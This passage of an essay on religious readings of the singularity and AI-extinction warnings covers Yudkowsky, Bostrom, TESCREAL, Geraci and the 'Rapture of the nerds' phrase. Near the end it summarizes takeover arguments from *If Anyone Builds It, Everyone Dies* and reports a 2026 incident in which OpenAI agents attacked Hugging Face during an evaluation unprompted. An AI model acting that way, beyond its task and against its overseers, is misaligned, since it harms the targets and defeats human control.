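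Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the Extropians' list in his teens and has traced his interest in the singularity to Vinge's fiction and essays. Vinge's 1993 essay quotes Good's 1965 argument about ultraintelligent machines and a 1958 tribute in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. None of these writers cites a religious source for the forecast. Even Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which is critical of the idea, traces its origins to the Cold War and the RAND Corporation, the American think tank where strategists planned for nuclear war and, in the essay's account, came to treat intelligence as pure calculation.

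Yudkowsky got the forecast of superintelligence from secular sources, but he also found in it a purpose for humanity. He wrote in a 1996 essay that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself. A few years later he reasoned that if life has an objective meaning, a superintelligence would be better placed to find it, so people should build one. Blumenberg's theory requires this kind of evidence. Yudkowsky abandoned the position when he concluded that a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be good. He had grown up in an Orthodox Jewish family, so if he inherited anything religious, it did not come through the Church.

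### Whose ancestor was Francis Bacon?

Transhumanists trace their history to the Enlightenment. Bostrom finds the roots of their philosophy in the "rational humanism" of Newton, Hobbes, Locke, Kant and Condorcet. Condorcet asked whether medicine might one day extend human life without any fixed limit. Like many others, Bostrom dates the start of the Enlightenment to Bacon's *Novum Organum*. According to Critical Posthumanism, an online reference work, More proposed a new calendar whose year zero would be the year the book was published.

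Noble and the transhumanists therefore cite the same ancestor, Bacon, and the same book. Noble emphasises its passage about repairing the Fall, while Bostrom emphasises its programme of using science to master nature and improve people's lives. A transhumanist who admires the programme has certainly borrowed from Bacon, but that doesn't show that they also adopted the doctrine of the Fall. More wanted to honour Bacon's experimental method. To show that More also inherited something religious from Bacon, Noble would have to identify a feature of More's thinking that the method doesn't explain. The best candidate is probably More's confidence that growth has no limits.

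Bostrom's version is also selective. Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, writing on the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog, observes that such histories make transhumanism appealing as a better version of the Enlightenment, without its conceptual shortcomings. But Bostrom begins with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who looked for a plant that would give him immortality, and with the Taoists who tried to live forever. Noble's scheme does not explain these examples well, because the wish to escape death is far older than Christianity and much more widespread. The specifically biblical element could be the expectation that everyone's condition will change together, once, at the end of a history that was leading up to it.

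Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg, covers many of the same people as Noble in *Virtual Immortality* (2021), first published in German in 2004. He gives more room to secular sources, such as the eighteenth-century idea that humans are machines, theories of progress and evolution, and cybernetics, the post-war science of control and feedback. Teilhard and Tipler are one line among several in his history. His account fits the surviving texts better than a single line of descent from the monasteries does.

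The political scientist Henry Farrell proposes alchemy as another ancestor. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, reviews *More Everything Forever*, a critical book on Silicon Valley's futurism by the science writer Adam Becker. Farrell sees in artificial general intelligence the alchemist's old dream of being rich, young and immortal. In Programmable Mutter's *Vico's Singularity*, he recalls how Renaissance alchemists won the support of rulers such as Rudolf II, the Holy Roman Emperor, who squandered his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone. The comparison describes the relationship between visionaries and their funders well, but it shows only a resemblance. Farrell admits that Becker himself bases his argument on science fiction, where the borrowing is easy to document, since Clarke read Bernal, Vinge wrote novels, and Yudkowsky read Vinge.

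### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres published their paper on the TESCREAL movements in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, describes the paper as an account of how artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can) became a dominant goal in the field. They attribute this to a set of values rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.

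Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first relied on controlling who had children, including by force. The second began late in the twentieth century, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to improve people through individual choice, and they place transhumanism in this wave. Their most important link between the two is Huxley, who named transhumanism and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom introduces him as a distinguished biologist, the first director-general of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund, without mentioning the society. Bostrom does discuss eugenics, and reports that American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963. But he presents transhumanism as a break with that past because it leaves the choice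 to individuals. Much of the disagreement is about whether voluntary improvement counts as eugenics, which historical evidence cannot settle.

Gebru and Torres are most convincing when they show the continuity of people and institutions. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were all on the Extropians' list. Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which became a centre of longtermism (the view that the long-term future should weigh very heavily in our decisions) and shared offices with effective altruists. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, and at its 2010 conference the founders of the AI company DeepMind approached Peter Thiel, who became one of their first major investors. Bostrom, himself a participant, confirms the early part of this account in detail in a history he wrote nearly twenty years before Gebru and Torres.

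This continuity with eugenics, however, does little to show that these movements are a secular religion, because a line from the Eugenics Society to Oxford and California is weak evidence of a link to Christianity. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics for the magazine Truthdig, as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* explains, and their paper's genealogy is likewise about eugenics. The charge of religion depends on a separate claim, that twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope religion had given and created their own version of heaven. Huxley and More fit this claim well, as does Torres, who passed through New Atheism, a mid-2000s movement against religious belief, before turning to transhumanism, as van Geuns recounts on The Immanent Frame.

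In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts more of this than the title suggests. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who want opposite things, share premises an outsider would find odd: human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, and intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats both assuming that voters should choose their rulers. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat the premises of a conversation as the creed of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

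Brennan notes that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community religious, Brennan is happy to be for religion. The manifesto shows that this ambition is old and respectable, but it is an awkward example because it presented its humanism as a religion meant to replace older faiths.

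Brennan is more persuasive on why Torres disagrees with the people Torres criticises. Longtermists who rank AI above climate change do so because they think it is more likely to cause extinction. Anyone who came to agree with them about the probability would have reason to give AI a higher priority, whatever they thought of Teilhard or Huxley. On this view, genealogy does not resolve the main disagreement. Seth Lazar makes a different objection, that the TESCREAL account leaves out many parts of AI's history. A funder's transhumanist hopes may explain why one laboratory opened, but the history of AI also includes military contracts, academic statistics and the sale of advertising.

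The paper already contains some of Gebru and Torres's answer. Globaia, which has turned its table of affiliations into a public dataset, notes that not everyone associated with the seven movements holds all the views described, and that many AI workers are unaware of their proximity to them. The paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build artificial general intelligence, so Brennan's objection applies less to it than to Torres's broader journalism, which often presents the bundle as a single worldview. Brennan also accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether, and quotes a call to slow or completely halt innovation. Torres took a milder line in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, calling critique essential for fully realising whatever benefits these technologies might have. Andreessen seems to have enjoyed the label. Truthdig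 reports that his Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList" for a while.

### India and China as a check

If Christian descent is the main cause of these beliefs, engineers with the same technical knowledge but no Christian background should rarely expect machines to save or destroy humanity, and those who do should have learned the idea from Western sources. If the technical arguments are the main cause, the beliefs should spread as people become familiar with AI, regardless of their religious heritage.

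Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, has done the most sustained work on this question. He did fieldwork among scientists and engineers in Bangalore for *Temples of Modernity* (2018) and compared India with the United States in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Religion was plainly present in the Indian workplaces. People bless their tools, which now include computers, at the yearly festival of Ayudha Puja. But the singularity was a marginal interest, and discussions of AI were more likely to be about jobs and national development. So being religious isn't enough to make engineers expect a machine apocalypse. This is consistent with Noble's view that Christianity in particular matters, but equally consistent with an economic explanation, that people in a developing country ask first what a technology will do for employment.

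China offers a similar contrast. The science journalist Annalee Newitz argued in *New Scientist* in October 2026 that the idea of superintelligence repeats the Christian picture of an all-powerful God who rules through a class of priests. According to a summary of the article on the Russian news site 72news.ru, the Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan told Newitz that Chinese tradition has no single almighty God but many gods, who have particular duties and are more like powerful neighbours. Chinese people therefore imagine AI as a tool, an official, a helper or a member of the family, he said. In his view, their deepest fear is arriving late for another industrial revolution, whereas Americans want to know who will save or condemn them.

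The descent claim predicts the contrast Chen describes, but he also offers a rival explanation: a country that industrialised late and suffered for it has good reason to fear falling behind, whatever its religion. China also has traditions about the end of an age. Buddhist sects there repeatedly rose in expectation of Maitreya, the future Buddha who would renew the world. Moreover, Chen is one novelist generalising about two very large countries, and the contrast is less clear among specialists. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

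Such cases are hard to interpret because ideas cross borders. An opinion piece in Asia Times argues that China's Confucian and Daoist traditions leave it better prepared than most societies to guide superintelligence, and it predicts an epochal change when machines pass human ability. But it takes one of its main predictions, that work will become optional, from Elon Musk. Zhang and Zeng may likewise have first met the extinction argument in English. That would fit the descent claim's prediction that the idea spread from the West, but only weakly, because a scientist in Beijing can check an argument's premises without inheriting the religion of the person who first made it. A better test would compare researchers in several countries, matched by training and seniority, to see whether their religious upbringing still predicts what they expect from AI.

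## The singularity compared with religious salvation

Critics can connect the singularity with religion more easily by comparing texts than by tracing who read whom, because they need only the texts and a list of what they share. Robert Geraci made the best-known scholarly comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) named three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the present world, desire for a new heavenly world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He then looked for the same elements in popular science books about robots and AI. For a 2010 book with the same main title, he also interviewed AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online virtual world.

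### Geraci's three features

The ancient texts Geraci discusses include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul, and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. These texts predict that God will soon defeat the powers of evil, set up a new kingdom, and give the righteous glorified bodies to live in it forever. His main modern texts are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

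Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, supports each feature with quotations. For alienation, he cites Moravec's complaint that the worst aspect of a person's death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Moravec also blames the body because people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades in which to think. For the new world, Geraci cites Moravec's prediction that intelligent machines will spread across the universe and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". For the new bodies, he quotes Kurzweil, who expects people to copy their minds into machines (uploading) and wrote in 1999 that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine".

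In the ancient texts, God has fixed the outcome in advance. Moravec and Kurzweil give that role to evolution, which they think has moved from biology into technology and will inevitably produce superhuman machines. Kurzweil bases this on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that orderly systems such as human culture improve exponentially. He treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one example.

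Geraci's matches are real, but they depend partly on describing both sides in general terms. The book of 4 Ezra laments that the wicked prosper while God's people suffer, and it predicts a judgement, whereas Moravec is distressed that brains are slow. The word "alienation" covers both complaints, but nobody in Moravec's story has done anything wrong, and there is no final judgement. The comparison between transformed bodies has a similar problem, because Paul expected God to change the body and Moravec would be glad to leave it behind. Geraci notes exceptions among his secondary authors. The engineer Kevin Warwick wants people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains, and the AI writer David Levy doesn't say exactly what will happen.

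Geraci also claims that these beliefs result from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. Yet he grants that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload a mind by studying ancient Christianity, and he thinks the connection is visible only in hindsight. That makes it weak evidence of a cause, since anyone who knows the outcome can usually find a precedent for it. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, ThePrint's extract from his 2022 book, adds that America's conflict with the Soviet Union produced anxieties that appear in science and popular culture as well as in religion. If the Cold War could make engineers think about the end of the world, there is less need to trace their beliefs to ancient texts.

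Geraci's best evidence for religious influence is a comparison with Japan. When Japanese factories introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori claimed that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood, though he has said that no one can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Japanese writers could therefore give robots a place in their religion without expecting them to replace the present world. The comparison supports Geraci's view that religion affects how people receive a technology. It is weaker evidence about why Moravec made his forecasts, because most of the Japanese examples concern how people treated existing robots. A fair comparison would need forecasts by Japanese roboticists.

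### Prestige and money

Geraci thinks that themes of salvation give these books cultural authority, and that the public should debate them because they affect which research gets funded. His main example is a series of conferences that the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored from 2001. Two foundation officials, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, edited the published volumes and argued that enhancing human performance should be a national priority. Bainbridge was also a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that aimed to make uploading possible.

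Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a bill to fund nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). A 2007 report by its Joint Economic Committee discussed the singularity. Kurzweil then helped found Singularity University on a NASA campus in California, with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

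These cases show that believers had access to people with money, but not how much of the spending resulted from their belief. Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, but he does not separate Kurzweil's influence from that of the other advocates, and a senator could vote for the funding because of jobs or medicine.

Geraci also counts opposition as a sign of influence. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers, ran a special report on the singularity in which most contributors thought it very distant or impossible. Geraci takes its publication as proof that engineers took the idea seriously. By that standard, only a lack of discussion would count against him, and he did find some evidence of that. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed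 Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books, but he recruited through websites such as robots.net, and the figure doesn't show how many believed what they read.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

Outside universities, the comparison spread as a joke about the Rapture, an event that many evangelical Protestants expect, in which Christ suddenly takes true believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else to face years of disaster. In *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, the heroine uses the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to mock the Outwarders, who have left ordinary human life behind. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999), an enthusiastic review of the novel, quoted the phrase. A few months before that review, the business magazine Red Herring (1999)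 had already made the comparison in a review of Moravec's *Robot* that opened with Rapture novels and bumper stickers.

In The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion between readers and two novelists, a reader traced the phrase "the Rapture of the nerds" to MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*. Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had got it from somewhere else, so the novel is an early documented use but probably not the first. Another reader quoted a New York Times article that credited MacLeod with the phrase and included a remark by Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, that people who predict utopia always expect it before they die. Kurzweil fits that description, since he expects medicine to keep him alive until the singularity, when he would be 97.

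Stross and his fellow novelist Cory Doctorow used the phrase as the title of a 2012 comic novel. Its hero, Huw, hates technology and serves on a jury that decides which inventions to release into the world. Stross and Doctorow were less hostile to the singularity than their title suggests. Doctorow told readers that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they did its keenest promoters, and Stross said that if everyone uploaded to "AI heaven" tomorrow it would be "kind of cool". In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an earlier interview with Kurzweil, Doctorow had written that he couldn't tell whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. Singler uses the novel to discuss a wider pattern in such fiction, where religion survives only as a parody of something that purified humans should have outgrown. She also treats the singularity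 as an object of belief.

In *dude you broke the future* (2018), Stross gave up using the singularity to explain where the world is going because, he argued, "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion". He also saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI would arrive soon. This second reason is stronger because new machines could prove it wrong, whereas the singularity would look like a religion whether or not the machines worked.

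Other critics have applied the phrase to Kurzweil. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Farrell writes that Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* prophesied "the Rapture of the Nerds", as "one unkind critic called it". The phrase is at least seven years older than Kurzweil's book. It fits his views imperfectly, because he wants the whole universe to become intelligent, while the Rapture removes a chosen few from a world that gets worse.

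The science journalist John Horgan, one of the sceptics in the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* report, prefers the word "cult". In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls debating Kurzweil in 2008 in front of hundreds of "true believers", when he still found the idea funny. ChatGPT and the closeness of technology billionaires to President Trump changed his mind. He thinks the believers are too clever to worship God and so worship technology. His case against Kurzweil rests on science's slow progress against cancer and schizophrenia and on the mystery of how brains produce minds. These are fair objections to a forecast of immortality but weaker ones to a forecast about machines, and Horgan admits that ChatGPT surprised him.

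Horgan recommends Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), which attacks what Becker calls the ideology of technological salvation. Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, asks whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are possible and whether anyone should want them. In his account, the ideology reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, makes money for the people who promote it, and promises escape from all limits, including death and ordinary morality.

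In a talk that Horgan attended, Becker played a clip of Altman saying that once people have a powerful superintelligence, dealing with climate change "will not be particularly difficult". Horgan objects that the data centres needed to build it add to the problem. The clip is better evidence than any likeness to the Rapture, because it shows how someone can use a machine that doesn't exist yet as a reason to worry less about climate change. A government with no religious-sounding beliefs can make the same mistake by counting on future carbon capture to meet its climate targets.

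### "Rapture of the Nerds, Not"

Steven Kaas, a rationalist blogger, answered the joke comparing the singularity to the Rapture in a post called "Rapture of the Nerds, Not", and others have made similar points. They argue that a singularity would come from research and engineering, which outsiders can examine, whereas the Rapture requires a miracle. A singularity also would not reward people for believing in it. It might turn out badly for everyone, including those who predicted it, which is why some of them warn of extinction.

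The computer scientist Jaron Lanier disputes the point about believers, saying that they get an afterlife out of the singularity because they expect to have an advantage when it happens. A few enthusiasts do sound like missionaries. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked people to message friends or strangers on the first day of every month, so that greater awareness would bring the event sooner. But under Moravec's and Kurzweil's arguments, a person who dismissed uploading could still be uploaded. Wealth seems much more likely than faith to determine who is uploaded first.

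These replies work well against the joke, because the Rapture is mainly a separation of believers from everyone else. They are much weaker against Geraci's argument, because he already accepts that almost all the authors he studies reject the Jewish and Christian God, and a reward for the faithful is not one of his three features. The reply about bad outcomes fits Vinge, who thought the transition might turn out well or badly. It fits less well with the books Geraci chose, because he reads their authors as treating the transition as inevitable and good.

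Some defenders of the singularity have made the comparison with religion look stronger. Singularity Weblog's *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* responds to the novelist William Gibson, who had called the singularity a "Geek Rapture". It argues that the singularity is atheist because people will use science to gain real powers greater than those they imagined God had. This argument removes God but still expects people to gain godlike power, much as Huxley dropped the doctrines of religion but kept its purposes.

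A member of the Extropians' mailing list was more candid in a message titled *Re: The end of Apocalypses?*, written no later than 2002. The writer agreed that the singularity has many qualities of a classic apocalypse, and that believers in every apocalypse insist that this time it will really happen, then added, "But we probably really are right." The writer thus conceded the resemblance and left the belief to depend entirely on the technical case.

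### Three newer promises

The texts Geraci studied are now between twenty and forty years old, and different people now make the promises. Moravec was an academic and Kurzweil an inventor with a gift for publicity, but the best-known recent promises come from executives whose companies are building the machines.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) still has all three features. He describes the brain as slow and confined by the skull. He expects that in the 2030s, tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He predicts that by 2045 this will have multiplied human intelligence millions of times, and that intelligence will eventually spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into computing material. The subtitle is *When We Merge with AI*, and he gives more attention to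 repairing and extending the body than to abandoning it. Like *The Singularity Is Near*, the book also has a chapter on dangers, which Geraci's three features leave out.

The comparison with religious salvation is harder to apply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he suggests that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks it could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. But he warns that it is dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms", and he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

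Amodei's disclaimer proves little by itself, since someone who had noticed the resemblance might disown it and carry on. The content of his essay supports him better. He complains about particular diseases and about poverty, and does not regard having a body as a misfortune. His new world is the present one with faster progress, and he spends several paragraphs on what would slow that progress, such as experiments that take time and people who resist change. He bases the figure of 150 years on the near doubling of life expectancy during the twentieth century. The transformed body appears only in a weak form, as a longer life and more control over weight, appearance and fertility. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but leaves it out because it probably lies beyond the period he discusses. The most Edenic thing about the essay is its title, which comes from a Richard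 Brautigan poem about people who return to nature while machines watch over them.

Altman writes more about the heavenly world and almost nothing about bodies. In "The Intelligence Age" (2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away, and that the future would be so bright that no one could do it justice by writing about it now. He expected people to eventually fix the climate, settle space and discover all of physics. But in "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, though some might choose to "plug in". He describes the present as already marvellous by the standards of earlier generations, which is very different from the despair that Geraci found in Moravec.

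Altman's 2024 essay supports Geraci's point about funding more directly than anything Geraci cites. Altman argued that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over and mostly a tool for the rich. He therefore uses the promise of a new age to call for data centres, which his own company needs. But commercial interest can explain this argument without any influence from the Book of Revelation, since a railway promoter could have made the same kind of argument.

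### Who chooses the features?

The new world has therefore lasted best of the three features. Whether Amodei's essay counts as apocalyptic depends on how strictly the reader defines the other two. It doesn't count if alienation means feeling trapped in the world as it is and transformation means gaining an immortal body. If any serious complaint about the present and any lasting change to the body are enough, the essay is apocalyptic, but so is a campaign against malaria, whose supporters deplore the present, promise a world without the disease and alter people's bodies with a vaccine.

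The number of features is also adjustable, and Geraci has since raised it to four by counting the division between mind and body separately. If he had chosen divine judgement, reward for the faithful and a message revealed by God, Moravec, Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman would all have failed the comparison. Those features are at least as prominent in Revelation as the ones he picked, though he could reasonably answer that he was comparing the structure of the hope, not its theology.

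*The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common*, an article in the American religious magazine First Things, is one of the less careful comparisons. It matches the two point by point. One point is that believers in the Rapture accept religion while believers in the singularity accept the "quasi religion" of scientism, but this assumes that belief in the singularity is like a religion, which the list is supposed to show. The article also claims that both events lead to universal peace and the restoration of Eden. In the usual evangelical timetable, the Rapture leads first to years of disaster, and the peaceful kingdom comes later. The article merges the Rapture with that later kingdom, which makes the Rapture seem more like the singularity than it is.

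The choice of texts matters just as much. A scholar who starts with Kurzweil will find religion, because he called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion. Good's 1965 paper and the contributors' articles in *IEEE Spectrum* contain very little of it. Amodei and Altman are no more representative than Kurzweil, since both run companies and write partly to win over the public. Geraci justifies his selection by the books' influence. That is a good reason to study them, but it limits his conclusion to what influential popularisers wrote.

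In a fairer test, readers who did not know the hypothesis would score unlabelled passages for their resemblance to religious salvation. Some passages would come from a random sample of books about AI, and others from promises about technologies such as fusion power or gene therapy. If the passages on other technologies scored as high as those on AI, the resemblance would be a feature of technological promises in general.

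## AI extinction warnings compared with apocalyptic prophecy

The three features that Geraci found in books about robots and AI all describe promises, so they don't help much in analyzing the views of people who expect AI to kill everyone. Critics still call these people apocalyptic prophets, a phrase that conflates two kinds of ancient text. An apocalypse reveals an end that God has already settled, whereas many Hebrew prophets warned of a disaster so that their listeners could avert it.

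### What counts as an apocalypse

In the 1970s a group of biblical scholars led by John Collins tried to settle which ancient texts counted as apocalypses. *Apocalypse* (Collins, Yarbro Collins and colleagues, 1979) surveyed the Jewish, Christian, Gnostic, Greek, Roman and Persian candidates that they could plausibly date to between 250 BCE and 250 CE. They thought earlier scholars had generalised from a few famous books. They listed the recurring features and defined the genre by those that all the texts shared.

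They define an apocalypse as a story in which an otherworldly being, usually an angel, reveals a coming salvation and an existing supernatural world to a human. Collins called transcendence the key word. The knowledge comes from beyond the human world, and the salvation overcomes the limits of human life, including death. Supernatural powers bring about any judgement or destruction. Some of the texts don't describe the end of the world, only what happens to individuals after they die.

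AI warnings are not apocalypses in this sense, because the people who issue them do not claim to have received them from an angel. But Collins distinguished the genre from "apocalyptic eschatology", an outlook that can appear in other kinds of writing and that scholars may recognise by analogy. In *The Genre Apocalypse Reconsidered* (2016) he also accepted that genres have unclear boundaries and that people recognise them from a few clear examples. A critic can therefore accept that AI warnings belong to a different genre and still argue that they share the outlook. That argument would only be about resemblance, since Collins insisted that similar texts need not be historically related and doubted that even the ancient texts had a common origin.

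Later scholars added a purpose to the definition of an apocalypse. In the version posted by Felix Just, a Jesuit, an apocalypse is meant to interpret the present in light of the supernatural world and the future, and to influence its audience "by means of divine authority". People who warn about AI also want to change what others do, but they have to rely on argument or professional standing.

### Warnings that people can act on

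The Book of Jonah contains the best-known conditional prophecy, one whose fulfilment depends on how people respond. God sends Jonah to the Assyrian city of Nineveh, where he announces, without mentioning any condition, that it will fall in forty days. The king and his people fast, put on sackcloth and give up their violence in the hope that God will change his mind. God does, and Jonah is furious. The Book of Jeremiah states the general rule that if God threatens a nation and it turns from its evil, he will relent.

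In the Bible, Jonah warns that Nineveh will be destroyed, its people repent, and God spares the city. This puts Jonah in an awkward position, because a warning that works leaves no disaster to prove it was right. People who demand a halt to the development of superintelligence would have the same problem if governments stopped it.

*Apocalyptic Literature*, a page on the Christian website Monergism, lists a deterministic view of history and the optimism that goes with it among the traits more common in apocalyptic than in prophetic texts. The optimism is understandable, since people who believe God has settled the outcome in their favour can endure a great deal in the meantime.

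Some apocalyptic warnings are conditional. Several of the letters to seven churches that open Revelation threaten a punishment that the church can escape by repenting. Christians have also disagreed about whether they can affect the timing of the end. In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, the medieval historian Matthew Gabriele suggests that Calvinists, who believe in predestination, would see little they could do to change it. He thinks Catholics and Orthodox Christians have been more willing to believe that a reform movement or a divinely anointed king might delay the end. But repentance in Revelation still doesn't cancel the Last Judgement.

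### Two warnings about AI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers train an AI system rather than writing its aims, adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. The system may end up with aims its makers never intended, they say, and nobody can reliably read those aims from the numbers. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.

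Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a system with such aims became far more capable than people, it would have uses for the planet's matter and energy and no reason to leave humans a share. They don't claim to know how it would win, but compare it to a strong chess program, which a spectator can expect to beat an amateur without predicting its moves. They also think humanity would get only one attempt, because a serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

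Critics can dispute every step of this argument. The chess comparison, for example, assumes the contest would depend mainly on intelligence, but a machine trying to take over the world would also need factories and power stations, and probably human help for some time. But critics can also test parts of the argument by examining how trained systems behave.

The warning in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, and the book ends by asking governments to make sure that nobody builds superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that bans the work and puts large collections of AI chips under monitoring. If a state refused to comply and nothing else worked, they would have other states destroy its data centre. This is the most unusual part of the proposal, but it has precedents in nuclear policy, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor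 in 1981.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a milder warning from inside the industry, for two reasons. The first is that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far short of extinction, but he expects the possible damage to grow if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

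Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and he cites bank supervision as a precedent. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on limits to the speed of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that includes audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, so he rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

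| | Revelation | Jonah | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | A vision from God, through Christ and an angel | God speaks to the prophet directly | Reasoning about how AI training works | Faster AI research and a recent attack by AI agents |
| Agent of destruction | God, with Satan's forces also at work | God | A superintelligence with aims nobody chose | AI systems out of control, and people who misuse AI |
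| Moral verdict | God condemns the wicked and vindicates the faithful | Nineveh is wicked | The builders are reckless, but guilt has no effect on who dies | Building too fast is reckless |
| Fate of a chosen group | The faithful live with God | No chosen group: God spares the whole city | Nobody survives | No chosen group |
| What follows the end | A new heaven and a new earth | The city carries on | The machine carries on without people | No end foretold: severe damage if safeguards fail, cures and abundance if they hold |
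| Can action prevent it? | No, though individuals can repent | Yes, by repentance | Yes, by a worldwide ban | Yes, by slowing down and using the time for safety work |

In both AI warnings, as in the story of Jonah, people can prevent the disaster, but the reasons differ. Nineveh is in danger because its people are wicked, so they can save it by repenting. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone just as surely if good people built it, and their remedy is to keep track of the chips used to build AI.

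Amodei's language sometimes resembles that of a moral trial. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which he described "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" that would test humanity as a species. The word "inevitable" recalls the prophecy in Revelation, but he made the damage depend on whether people intervened quickly, so he considers the test inevitable but not its result.

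### Apocalypse without a kingdom

Revelation ends with a new world, while the AI book ends with an empty one. The German philosopher Günther Anders, writing about nuclear war, called the second kind of ending the "naked apocalypse", a downfall with nothing after it (*Apocalypse without Kingdom*, translated posthumously; Anders, 2019). Christians had expected a downfall and then God's kingdom. People who believed in progress expected the kingdom without the downfall, because they thought the world was bound to improve. Communists expected both, with the revolution as the apocalypse and the classless society as the kingdom. Anders thought hardly anyone had considered a downfall alone, apart from the natural philosophers who speculated about the heat death of the universe.

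Yudkowsky and Soares predict what Günther Anders called a "naked apocalypse", one with no kingdom after it. Yudkowsky does hope that intelligence descended from humanity will one day spread to the stars, which is his version of the kingdom, but he thinks the disaster would prevent it. In Revelation, the disasters clear the way for the kingdom. Amodei is closer to the believers in progress Anders described, who expected a kingdom without an apocalypse, because the cures he hopes for don't require a collapse first.

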